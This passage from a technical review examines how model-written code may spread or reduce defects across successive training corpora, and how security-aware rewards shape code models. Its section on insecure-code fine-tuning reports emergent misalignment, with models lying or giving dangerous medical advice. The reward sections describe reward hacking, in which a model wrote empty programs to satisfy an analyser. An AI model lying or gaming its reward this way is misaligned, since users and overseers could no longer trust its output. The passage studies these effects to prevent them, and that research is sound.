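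With these numbers, $d^*$ is 37.5%. The table shows where a defect with a human rate of 30% settles under other assumptions:

| Model-written share | $g=0.8$ | $g=1$ | $g=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29.3% | 30% | 30.7% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 37.5% |
| 75% | 18.8% | 30% | 75% |

Whether the defect becomes more or less common depends only on whether $g$ is above or below 1. The model-written share determines how far the rate moves and how long this takes. With $a=75\%$ and $g=1.2$, for example, the rate is only 48% after five rounds, although it eventually approaches 75%.

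Once $ag$ reaches 1, the defect rate in the formula no longer levels off. If models write 80% of the code and $g$ is 1.25, the rate rises by 6 percentage points every round, and human code no longer stops the increase. If $ag$ is above 1, the increase gets larger each round. A model can't write the defect in more than 100% of its programs, so $g$ can't exceed $1/d$ and must eventually fall as the defect spreads. By the time this limit forces $g$ down, nearly all model-written code would have the defect.

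Real corpora also keep old code, which slows the change. The resting point stays the same if $a$ now means the model-written share of the code added in each round. Assuming a fixed human rate is a more serious simplification, because people copy from public code and may pick up habits from their assistants.

Song and colleagues analyse the extreme case in which no new human code enters the loop. If the next model trains on everything the current one writes, it learns only to imitate that model, and nothing moves a defect's frequency back toward its rate in human code. If a fixed filter selects the training code, the code most likely to pass makes up a larger share each round until, in theory, only that code remains.

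### What raises or lowers the ratio

An assistant's temperature setting affects $g$ directly because it controls how strongly the assistant favours likelier tokens. At a temperature of 1, the assistant samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and lower temperatures exaggerate the differences. For a single choice between a flawed and a sound pattern, a temperature $T$ raises the odds of the flawed one to the power $1/T$. At $T=0.7$, a flawed pattern with a probability of 90% appears 96% of the time, which gives a $g$ of about 1.06. One with a probability of 30% appears 23% of the time, giving a $g$ of about 0.77, and one with a probability of 10% appears 4% of the time, giving a $g$ of about 0.42.

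Low temperatures therefore make majority defects more common and minority defects rarer. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) report a result consistent with this in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*. When starting a project, the open models they tested, which had default temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, used fewer different libraries than the closed models, which had a default of 1.0, though the two groups also differ in many other ways.

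As with deprecated calls, amplification depends on how common a pattern is in similar code. Suppose a third of all files are old scripts, 80% of which have a certain flaw, and the rest are newer files, 5% of which have it. The overall rate is 30%. A model that always picks the more common pattern for each kind of file writes the flaw in every old script and in none of the newer files, for a rate of 33%. A defect found in a minority of files can therefore have a $g$ above 1.

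Training on tests can change $g$ much more than decoding does, and the direction depends on the tests. In the largest model that Yao and colleagues trained, this training nearly eliminated safe database queries but had little effect on more varied security tasks.

The surrounding repository also matters, as Sun and colleagues showed by giving agents secure and insecure versions of the same project. This should often push $g$ toward 1, where a defect persists without becoming more common, because an agent that copies the surrounding code reproduces that code's defect rate.

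Developers review and maintain code before a crawler collects it, so the $g$ that matters for training is the one for code that remains in repositories, not for everything models write. $g$ falls if maintainers delete flawed model-written code more often than flawed human code, and rises if they check model-written code less carefully than human code.

### Contrast, injection and deprecated calls

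Low-contrast text is a plausible candidate for amplification. WebAIM found it on 83.9% of popular home pages, and Huq and colleagues found it on all 90 of their generated sites. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a $g$ of about 1.2, the highest value possible at that starting rate. The comparison makes the human pages look better than they should, because the generated sites went through more thorough checks. Models had probably also written some of the home pages. The share of pages with low-contrast text cannot grow much further, although the number of faint labels on each page could still rise.

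Model-written code would probably make SQL injection less common. If Veracode is right that unsafe queries far outnumber safe ones in public code, the corpus rate is above 50%, while current models fail about 16% of Veracode's SQL injection tasks. That would put $g$ below a third. With $g$ at a third and models writing half of the new code, the flaw would settle at 60% of its human rate. Public queries differ from test tasks, but this estimate of $g$ would have to be too low by a factor of three before model-written code made injection more common. For log injection, there is no human rate to compare with.

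The experiment by Wang and colleagues allows a closer estimate for deprecated calls. About 32% of the original functions used the deprecated call, and the models' deprecated usage rate was 25% to 38%. This gives a $g$ between roughly 0.8 and 1.2, so the models fall on both sides of the dividing line. However, the 32% describes the researchers' sample of functions, not the models' training data.

### Lock-in to older libraries

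A new function begins with no examples in public code, so the time the corpus takes to adjust matters more than where it eventually settles. Suppose a library replaces a function that every program uses, and people immediately cut the old call to 20% of their new code. If models write half of all new code with $g=1$, the old call's share in successive rounds of new code is 60%, 40% and 30%. If models write three quarters of new code, the share is 80%, 65% and 54%. In this example, models don't amplify the old call in the long run, but they keep it common for several rounds after people have mostly stopped using it.

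According to the lock-in argument, the same amplification applies to whole libraries. Assistants suggest the libraries they know best, developers accept the suggestions, and the resulting code gives the next model more examples of those libraries. A newer library may then never gather enough public code for models to learn it well. Developers might also stop using it because models don't know it well, which would make it less common in human-written code too.

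Twist and colleagues measured the first link in this chain with eight models that are now old. They gave the models 525 Python tasks that didn't name a library. NumPy, a library for numerical work, appeared in answers to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. When asked for the initial code for a database project, every model chose SQLAlchemy in at least 99 of 100 attempts.

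Each model used 32 to 39 libraries across the 525 tasks, and the reference solutions used 34. Twist and colleagues take the models' range as a lack of diversity, but it is weak evidence that models in particular lack diversity. The prompts required an external library, although the preferences were similar when the researchers varied that instruction. An established library can also be the sensible choice because it is more likely to work with other software.

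*The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) found that models do better with popular languages and frameworks, which gives developers another reason to stay with them. The paper could not separate any amplification by AI from the advantages that popular tools already had.

Current agents return to familiar designs even when nobody asks them to. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, asked agents to build 15 libraries from descriptions that left the design open. On 11 of them, the agents reproduced the main design ideas of an existing human-written library. For a Rust library that reads command-line options, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable copied an older, longer interface style from the well-known library clap, rather than the shorter one clap also offers. Copying did no obvious harm, since the libraries by the best designer, Claude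 Opus 5.5, worked slightly better for other agents than the human-written ones.

The best evidence against lock-in comes from *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025), which compared the same programmers at times when they used AI more and less. The average American level of use in late 2024 was associated with 2.2% more libraries that were new to the programmer and 3.5% more new combinations of libraries. This counts against the idea that assistants confine people to what they already know, but it doesn't settle the matter for recently released libraries, because a library that is new to a programmer may be ten years old. The study also can't rule out that programmers turned to AI because they were already starting something unfamiliar.

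### How much new code models write

The most quoted figure is from Google, whose chief executive said in April 2026 that 75% of its new code was AI-generated, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026). The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. Because Google keeps most of its code private, these figures are a better guide to how fast $a$ can rise inside a company than to what a public crawler would collect.

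Agents wrote the first draft of 17% of GitHub pull requests in March 2026 and more than 40% in September. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) takes these figures from GitHub's annual report, whose totals generally include private repositories.

Several other counts rely on marks that agents leave in public code. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent pull requests across GitHub. AI World (2026) tracked a million repositories of important open-source software. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* looked at AI developers' public projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* counted commits in projects with at least one commit from an agent.

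| What researchers or companies counted | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | 75% | April 2026 |
| GitHub pull requests that an agent drafted | over 40% | September 2026 |
| Public pull requests with a visible agent mark | 17.8% | November 2026 |
| Pull requests with traceable AI use in AI developers' projects | 17% | mid-2026 |
| Pull requests with an agent as co-author in a million repositories | 10% | May 2026 |
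| Commits with an agent's mark in projects that had any | 6.7% | March 2026 |

The lower figures are minimums, and some may be far too low. In its October 2025 data, the census found 850,157 commits by Claude Code when it combined two kinds of evidence, but searching for the agent's own account recovered only 3.3% of them. A separate dataset contains 814,522 pull requests opened by OpenAI's Codex, but the census found only 843 commits marked as Codex's. Many projects squash a pull request into a single commit when they merge it, which removes the agent's signature.

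Amplifying's series also shows pull requests by Copilot's agent falling 99% in four weeks and those by Google's agent Jules falling to nine a week, which looks more like missing data than a real decline. The same report gives a share of 30.1% for October across 32 programming languages, well above the 17.8% in its later sample.

Detecting AI-written code from the code itself does not depend on tools leaving a signature, but it introduces other errors. Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier on human functions from 2018 and on model-written versions of similar functions. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of American contributors' new Python functions by December 2024, when visible agent activity was still small. That would include code from autocomplete tools, which leave no signature. However, *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) found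 that other detectors flagged 82% of one project's code as probably model-written in 2021, before AI coding tools were in wide use, and only 70% in 2025. Those detectors were evidently responding to something other than AI authorship.

In a small sample from the census, commits by the agent OpenHands added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for human commits in the same projects. Models could therefore have written a larger share of the text than of the commits.

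For public code written in late 2026, an $a$ of 20% to 40% is a reasonable guess. At those shares, with $g$ between 0.8 and 1.2, a defect found in 30% of human-written code would settle at a rate between 26% and 35%. If $a$ for public code reached Google's 75%, the range would widen to between 19% and 75%.

### Filtering, dates and labels

A corpus builder can use an analyser to remove flawed programs before training. Suppose it removes half of them. With $h=30\%$, $a=50\%$ and $g=1.2$ relative to the filtered corpus, the defect rate in new code settles at about 23% instead of 37.5%. The builder wouldn't need to know whether people or models wrote the flawed programs, but the filter works only for defects that the analyser can find.

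Crude filters like those used on Codex's training data, which checked for features such as very long lines, wouldn't catch ordinary code from a current model. Deduplication, which removes repeated files or passages, could lower the model-written share of the data if models' programs tend to resemble each other more than people's do. But it wouldn't catch the same injectable query in two otherwise different programs.

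Dates separate human-written code from model-written code more cleanly. Code from before 2021 contains almost no output from current kinds of code model, which is why Daniotti and colleagues used functions from 2018 as their human examples. But a corpus limited to such code would lack every library function added since then, which would make the problem of deprecated calls worse. A builder could instead keep recent code and give less weight to commits with an agent's mark. That requires collecting the project's history as well as its files, and it misses model-written code that has no such mark.

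Model output can also reach training without passing through a repository. According to a notice on GitHub's *Agent-driven development in Copilot Applied Science* page, the company will train its models on inputs, outputs and code snippets from individual Copilot users unless they opt out. GitHub can tell which text in that data the model produced, but the data may include suggestions that developers would never have kept in a project.

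Little is known about how laboratories combine these methods. He and colleagues point out in their review that undisclosed sources prevent researchers from reliably tracing a model's output back to its training data. Outsiders therefore don't know how much of any current commercial corpus is model-written, how much weight recent code gets, or whether a filter has already removed some of the flaws. The human rate $h$ is also getting harder to measure, since unmarked code from the past few years may have been written by a person or a model. A laboratory could estimate $g$ for deprecated calls by counting them in its own corpus and in the code its model writes for similar tasks.

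## Experiments that retrain models on flawed or model-written code

Researchers have often trained models on the output of earlier models, but mostly to see whether the new models get worse overall, not whether a particular flaw becomes more common. The first experiments used text and images, and few experiments have used code.

### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) use the term "model collapse" for the decline of models trained on earlier models' output. The models first lose rare patterns, and later their output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data.

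The simplest case is a model that copies the frequencies in its training data perfectly. Suppose it writes a new corpus of $M$ programs in each round, and the next model learns from that corpus alone. A pattern that appears once per corpus on average has a chance of

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^M \approx 37\%$$

of not appearing at all, and once it is gone it can't come back. After enough rounds, only one pattern is left. The chance that a given pattern survives equals its original share. If 30% of login pages have the injectable query, it has a 30% chance of taking over and a 70% chance of dying out.

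On average, this process does not change how common a defect is. It is also extremely slow for common patterns such as login pages, where it takes roughly as many rounds as there are login pages in the corpus. Only rare patterns, such as the first uses of a newly released function, are at risk within a few rounds.

Real models also make their own errors. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it continue every passage, and trained the next model on the continuations. When trained without any of the original text, later models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia articles. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor. The models wrote their continuations with beam search, which looks for the most likely text, so they probably lost variety faster than with ordinary sampling.

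### Adding synthetic data to real data

Many early studies of model collapse discarded the old data in every round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping it. The researchers trained language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories, had each model write a new set, and trained the next model from scratch. Error on test stories rose over the rounds when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones. Models trained on equally large sets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly, so the amount of data doesn't fully explain the difference.

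For a sequence of simple linear models, they also proved that the error stays bounded. With replacement, each round adds about the same amount of error. If all earlier data stay in the training set, round $i$ adds only about $1/i^2$ as much, so after $n$ rounds the two totals compare as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}1=n \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}<\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64.$$

Public code grows more like the second case, because human-written programs stay on GitHub when agents add new ones. But the experiments don't show that keeping the original data preserves everything. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories. In a similar test with pictures of faces, the models stopped generating details such as glasses even though the original pictures stayed in the training set.

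Later theoretical results differ on whether training on synthetic data causes collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that a standard method of fitting models can avoid collapse even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero, if each round has enough data and certain assumptions hold. It also constructs cases where the assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly. Some of the disagreement is over terminology. *Position* (2025) shows that researchers define collapse in conflicting ways, sometimes within one paper. They have used the term both for an error that stops falling and for one that grows without limit, which is much more serious.

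Average error is also a poor measure of any particular defect. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) is more relevant because it tracks a bias that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. It tested how accurately text models identified people's occupations from their biographies, and how much that accuracy differed between men and women. Over repeated rounds of training on human text, the gap stayed at roughly 11 to 13 points. With synthetic text it reached 14 to 20, depending on the method, and it generally grew before scores on the general knowledge test MMLU fell significantly. So, at least in text models, a flaw can spread through successive models before scores on a standard benchmark clearly decline.

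### Five rounds of training on generated code

Song and colleagues tested the loop on four code models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. In each round, the current model wrote programs for a fixed set of prompts, a filter chose 5,000 of them, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on those for 3,000 steps. They compared five rules:

- No filter accepts everything.
- The compile filter accepts any program that Python can compile.
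- The quality filter rejects programs that are very short or repetitive.
- The perplexity filter has the model write 20,000 programs and keeps the quarter that the model itself rates as most probable, token by token.
- The self-rating filter also starts from 20,000 programs. It keeps the quarter with the highest value of $\log P(\text{good})-\log P(\text{bad})$, where the probabilities are the model's own for the words "good" and "bad" as a verdict on the program.

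The table shows how many of the 164 problems in HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, the models solved after each round:

| Model | Filter | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | None | 28 | 15 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| SantaCoder | Compile | 28 | 15 | 11 | 9 | 16 | 13 |
| SantaCoder | Self-rating | 28 | 18 | 13 | 12 | 10 | 17 |
| StarCoder2 | None | 45 | 27 | 25 | 19 | 20 | 17 |
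| StarCoder2 | Compile | 45 | 23 | 22 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| StarCoder2 | Self-rating | 45 | 32 | 25 | 19 | 18 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | None | 61 | 43 | 21 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Compile | 61 | 20 | 22 | 12 | 22 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | Self-rating | 61 | 23 | 22 | 19 | 14 | 20 |
| Code Llama | None | 47 | 30 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 22 |
| Code Llama | Compile | 47 | 29 | 28 | 25 | 22 | 28 |
| Code Llama | Self-rating | 47 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 24 | 26 |

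On MBPP+, a similar benchmark, the final scores were even further below the starting ones:

| Model | Start | No filter | Compile | Quality | Perplexity | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 29.4% | 1.9% | 3.4% | 6.9% | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| StarCoder2 | 49.2% | 17.2% | 7.4% | 9.8% | 11.4% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 58.2% | 8.2% | 12.7% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 7.1% |
| Code Llama | 38.8% | 21.4% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 17.5% | 14.8% |

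Every model got much worse whichever filter was used, and no filter was clearly best. Self-rating gave the highest final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models. On MBPP+, StarCoder2 and Code Llama did best with no filter.

Many of these differences could be chance. The paper describes 200 answers per problem, but every HumanEval+ score corresponds to a whole number of problems, as it would with one answer each. If the scores did come from one answer per problem, chance could easily move a score of 16 by four problems in either direction. A test with deliberate filter errors also suggests a lot of noise. The model kept 23% of its original HumanEval score with a correct compile filter, 4% when 5% of the filter's decisions were wrong, and 26% when 20% were wrong.

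The study also lacks a control model fine-tuned in the same way on 5,000 human-written programs. With the compile filter, Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 61 problems to 20 in the first round, when the original model had written all the training programs. Without the control, it is unclear how much of the damage came from generated code and how much from the fine-tuning procedure.

In a separate test, replacing 5% of the generated programs with fresh, verified code did not help. The model kept 18% of its original score, compared with 25% when it trained only on generated programs that had passed the same filter. This was a single run, so it is weak evidence against mixing in human code, especially at the much larger shares found in real corpora.

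### When self-review becomes a rubber stamp

The argument against self-review is clearer in Song and colleagues' mathematics than in their scores. Let $p(c\mid x)$ be the probability that the model writes program $c$ for prompt $x$, and let $r(x,c)$ be the chance that the reviewer accepts it. By the filtering rule given earlier, program $c$ then makes up this share of the accepted programs:

$$q(c\mid x)=\frac{p(c\mid x)\,r(x,c)}{\sum_{c'}p(c'\mid x)\,r(x,c')}.$$

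Suppose the reviewer has the same probability, $\kappa(x)$, of accepting each program the model is likely to write for a prompt $x$. The sum in the denominator is then also $\kappa(x)$, so the two cancel and $q(c\mid x)=p(c\mid x)$. Training on the accepted programs is therefore the same as training without a filter.

The theorem describes what happens once the reviewer stops distinguishing between programs, but it doesn't prove that a model reviewing its own code will reach that point. Song and colleagues argue that it tends to, because models favour text in their own style. As a model's output narrows to that style, the model rejects less and less of it.

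The paper's best evidence comes from Qwen2.5-Coder in round five. Without a filter, 33.4% of the training programs passed a check for whether they could run, compared with 89.8% with the compile filter. Self-rating rejected three quarters of the candidates, but 32.0% of the programs it kept passed, so by then it was no better than chance at choosing programs that could run.

The paper also reports that acceptance scores rose while correctness fell. Its tables don't show this for self-rating, which always kept exactly a quarter of the programs. For the same reason, the self-rating filter never strictly met the theorem's condition. It still selected programs by some criterion other than whether they could run.

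Self-review can also work. If the model's chance of accepting any program is within $\varepsilon$ of an outside reviewer's, and the outside reviewer accepts at least a share $z_0$ of the model's output, the two distributions of accepted programs differ by at most $2\varepsilon/z_0$ in $L_1$ distance, which is twice the share of the distribution that changes. For example, if the model is within 5 percentage points of the outside reviewer, who accepts at least half of the programs, at most 10% of the training distribution changes.

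An external check can also let defects through. The compile filter accepted about 90% of Qwen2.5-Coder's programs in round five. Compiling a program catches syntax errors but doesn't detect queries vulnerable to injection, so the filter does not select against those queries in any round.

Song and colleagues measured only correctness, and they trained their models almost entirely on code the models themselves had written. Their results are a reason not to train a small model that way, but they can't show whether security or accessibility flaws would become more common in a corpus that people also contribute to.

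### Removing flawed functions from the training data

The closest test of non-functional defects covers just one round. Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Quality In, Quality Out*, fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on 4.4 million Python functions from public code. Semgrep, a static analyser, flagged 4.98% of them. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy without the flagged functions or those with syntax errors, and had both models write the same 551,641 functions. (The small fall in invalid programs mentioned earlier comes from this experiment.)

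Semgrep flagged 5.85% of the functions from the first model and 2.16% of those from the second. The two models scored 51% and 50% on HumanEval, so functional tests alone would not have revealed the improvement.

The overall rates suggest that the first model wrote flaws about 1.2 times as often as its training data contained them. But the ratio was very different for different types of flaw, as the number of issues per 100 functions shows. These figures are calculated from the published totals and rounded shares:

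| Type of issue | Training data | Model trained on all of it | Model trained on cleaned data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor practice, such as no time limit on a web request | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Maintainability | 1.4 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Security | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Security issues became less common without any cleaning, but maintainability issues became about six times as common. Most of the increase came from two flaws that were rare in the human code. The model often left off the parentheses needed to call a function, and it wrote `if` statements whose two branches did the same thing. Missing parentheses can break a program, so tests would catch some of these flaws.

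More than half of the security issues in the model's output remained after the fine-tuning data was cleaned, although Semgrep could find none in the cleaned data. They most likely came from DeepSeek-Coder's original training on 2 trillion tokens, which the researchers could not clean. The researchers used Semgrep both to clean the data and to score the results, so the experiment can't show whether flaws that Semgrep misses also became less common.

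### How to follow a defect through several models

No published experiment appears to have tracked a security, accessibility or maintainability flaw through several generations of code models. Improta and colleagues studied only one generation, and Shukla and colleagues had a model revise the same programs repeatedly but did not retrain the model.

A decisive experiment would start with a model and a corpus from before 2021, and count injectable queries, unlabelled buttons and deprecated calls. Researchers would run four versions of the loop for five rounds:

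- Only human-written code, with a fresh sample in each round.
- Half human-written and half model-written code, with no filter.
- The same mixture, keeping only model-written programs that pass functional tests.
- The same mixture, keeping only those that pass the tests and an analyser's checks for the three defects.

Each round would start from the same weights and use the same amount of data, so that only the corpus differed. The first version is the control missing from the experiment by Song and colleagues. If a defect were more common in the second version than in the first, that would show that model-written code amplifies it. Comparing the second and third versions would show whether selecting code that passes tests makes the defect more common, and comparing the third and fourth would show how much the analyser helps. The final count should use a different method from the filter,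 such as exploit tests for the injectable queries and human checks of the buttons.

In the earlier example of a half-human, half-model corpus, the first round raised the defect rate only from 30% to 33%. Telling those rates apart reliably would take about 3,800 login pages per version. Training results also vary by chance, so each version should be trained at least three times, which makes at least 60 runs in total.

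This experiment is practical with a small model. Each of Improta and colleagues' training runs took about 48 hours on three consumer graphics cards, so 60 runs would take 120 days on one such machine or 12 days on ten, plus the time to generate and check the programs. A more realistic version would add reinforcement learning on tests in each round, because such training nearly eliminated safe database queries in Yao and colleagues' experiment.

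### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Insecure training code can also change how a model behaves outside coding. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on conversations in which the assistant always supplied insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the fine-tuned model sometimes answered unrelated questions by praising Nazis, lying about facts or giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

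The original experiment had two controls. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests didn't become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when users had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because a legitimate one gives the assistant a reason to write insecure code without bad intentions.

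Dubiński and colleagues repeated the second control with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when they worded the questions like the training requests, mentioning a class and a legitimate purpose, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The figure was 0.3% for GPT-4o and near zero for GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code.

The effect also varies between models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites one attempt to reproduce it that succeeded consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and another that found rates well under 1%. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

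A small share of insecure code in the training data can be enough to make a model give misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure examples with ordinary helpful chat. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt asked it to format them as a Python string. A mixture with 5% insecure code still had some effect.

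This doesn't show that the accidental flaws in public code have the same effect. The added examples were chat, so all the code the model trained on was still insecure, and the model could learn to behave badly whenever a prompt looked like coding. In public repositories, by contrast, safe and unsafe queries appear in similar files, and most flawed functions are surrounded by sound ones. Most public code also isn't an assistant's reply to someone who trusted it, and the control with explicit requests suggests that this relationship matters a lot.

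GPT-4o had almost certainly trained on plenty of ordinary insecure code before these experiments, but without the extra fine-tuning it gave no misaligned answers, even with the Python prompt. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because later safety training could have hidden an effect. When Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary chat examples, its misaligned answers to the standard questions nearly disappeared, but with the Python prompt 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned.

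Records of conversations with coding assistants are a more plausible source of trouble than public repositories, because they have the same form as the data in these experiments. Researchers could test their effect by fine-tuning one model on ordinary coding conversations, with flaws at their usual rate, and another on the same conversations with the flaws repaired.

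## Rewards, checks and prompts that target non-functional quality

Developers can make an unrewarded defect costly by adding a check for it to the reward. The simplest version is a weighted sum,

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{func}} + \beta R_{\text{sec}},$$

where $R_{\text{func}}$ measures whether a program works and $R_{\text{sec}}$ falls when an analyser finds security flaws. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters on contest-style puzzles, with the Python analyser Bandit providing the security score. Because small models fail nearly every puzzle, they gave partial credit for function: 0.2 if the code parses, 0.4 if it runs, 0.6 if it prints anything, and the rest according to how many tests it passes.

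Their pilot could not test the security term. Bandit found no flaws in any of the 20 programs they evaluated from each version of the model, so the term added the same 0.4 to every score. Contest puzzles offer few opportunities for security flaws, and 40% to 85% of the outputs, depending on the version, weren't valid Python, so the lack of warnings is weak evidence that the code was secure. The best version passed at least one test on only one of the 20 puzzles.

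The scoring rules also have a weakness: a program that only prints one word can outscore one that solves the puzzle insecurely. The first gets 0.6 for function and 1 for security, which makes 0.76 in total, while the second gets 0.60 if its security score is the worst possible. A correct and clean program still scores highest, at 1, but a model that rarely writes one could do better by printing something harmless than by risking a flawed solution.

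### Why a security reward also has to reward working code

Yao and colleagues ran into an extreme form of this problem. In early experiments, they rewarded a model only for code in which their analyser found no flaws, and it learned to write empty programs and comments. Such programs have no flaws to find. Their method, REAL, therefore uses

$$r = \alpha\,r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{function}},$$

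where $r_{\text{quality}}$ is 1 if the analyser finds nothing and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{function}}$ is the share of tests passed. Code that doesn't run gets −1. With equal weights, an empty program that runs without error earns 0.5, as does a working program with a flaw. Only a program that is both working and clean earns 1.

The earlier comparison of models before and after training on tests came from this study. The table adds the other two rewards for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of programs that worked, the share that were clean, and the share that were both:

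| Reward | SafeSQL | SecCodePLT+ | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65 / 88 / 59% | 30 / 39 / 11% | 59 / 16 / 11% |
| Tests only | 87 / 6 / 4% | 78 / 35 / 29% | 67 / 15 / 12% |
| Analyser only | 64 / 100 / 64% | 34 / 84 / 29% | 56 / 94 / 54% |
| Tests and analyser | 86 / 100 / 86% | 76 / 83 / 62% | 67 / 92 / 62% |

Adding the analyser to the tests barely reduced the number of working programs. On SafeSQL, the model wrote 74 working programs with tests alone, 3 of them clean, and 73 with the analyser added, all of them clean.

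The analyser-only reward did surprisingly little damage to this model but much more to the smallest one. On APPS+, the analyser passed 518 of the smallest model's 519 programs, but the number that worked fell from 102 to 23. A model that can already write working code may be less likely to start writing trivial programs, though three sizes of one model family are weak evidence for that.

Ordinary fine-tuning also achieved much of the improvement. When Yao and colleagues trained the largest model on correct and safe solutions, 73% of its SafeSQL programs and 46% of its SecCodePLT+ programs worked and were clean. Fine-tuning needs a reference solution for every task, whereas REAL needs only tests and an analyser.

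### A learned reward that limits how far the code may change

Many analysers are slow, cover a fixed list of flaws and need code that compiles. SecCoderX, a method by Wu and colleagues, replaces the analyser with a reward model. This is an 8-billion-parameter language model trained on known vulnerabilities to detect whether a program contains one specified type of flaw.

SecCoderX doesn't run tests either, because writing them for 24,000 training prompts would cost too much. It compares each new program with the one that the model wrote for the same prompt before training, and assumes that a similar program still does its job. The full reward is

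$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{ast}}).$$

Here $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the answer is correctly marked as code, and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. The length reward $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 for a program between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original, −0.5 for one that is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 for anything outside those limits. Finally, $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures how similar the two programs' structures are, from 0 to 1. The similarity values in these examples are invented:

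| Program | Format | Security | Length | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure, similar length, similarity 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Insecure, similar length | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Secure, 40% shorter, similarity 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 |
| Empty | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 | −3 |

The interaction term matters most for the program that is 40% shorter. Without the term, that program would score 2.5, more than the insecure original, so the model could increase its reward by deleting the risky feature. With the term, the program scores less. The empty program would score lower than the original either way.

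If the model misunderstood the task before training, SecCoderX rewards it for staying close to its original, mistaken program. The reward model also makes many errors. On four collections of vulnerable and safe code, it found 81% of the flaws on average, but about 41% of its alarms were false.

Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with SafeCoder, a 2024 method that fine-tunes a model on examples of secure code. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder with 7 billion parameters. The first three columns are averages over two security benchmarks, and the effective safety rate weights each secure program by how well it works.

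| Model | Secure | Functional score | Effective safety rate | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% | 79.9% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% | 62.1% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% | 82.7% |

SecCoderX made the code safer with little loss of function, but the improvement is modest. Wu and colleagues report a gain of about 10%, but this is relative and amounts to 2 to 3.5 percentage points in the three models tested. On CWEval, which measures function by running tests, the effective safety rate changed by between −0.9 and +3.9 points. The other benchmark, CyberSecEval, has no functional tests, so a language model judged whether the programs worked.

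Wu and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time. Without the length limits, the secure share fell by 5.7 points while function rose slightly. They suspect that the limits steer the model towards small repairs. Without the reward for structural similarity, function fell by 5.6 points, but the effective safety rate rose by half a point. The experiment supports limiting how much a program changes, but it does not show which limits work best.

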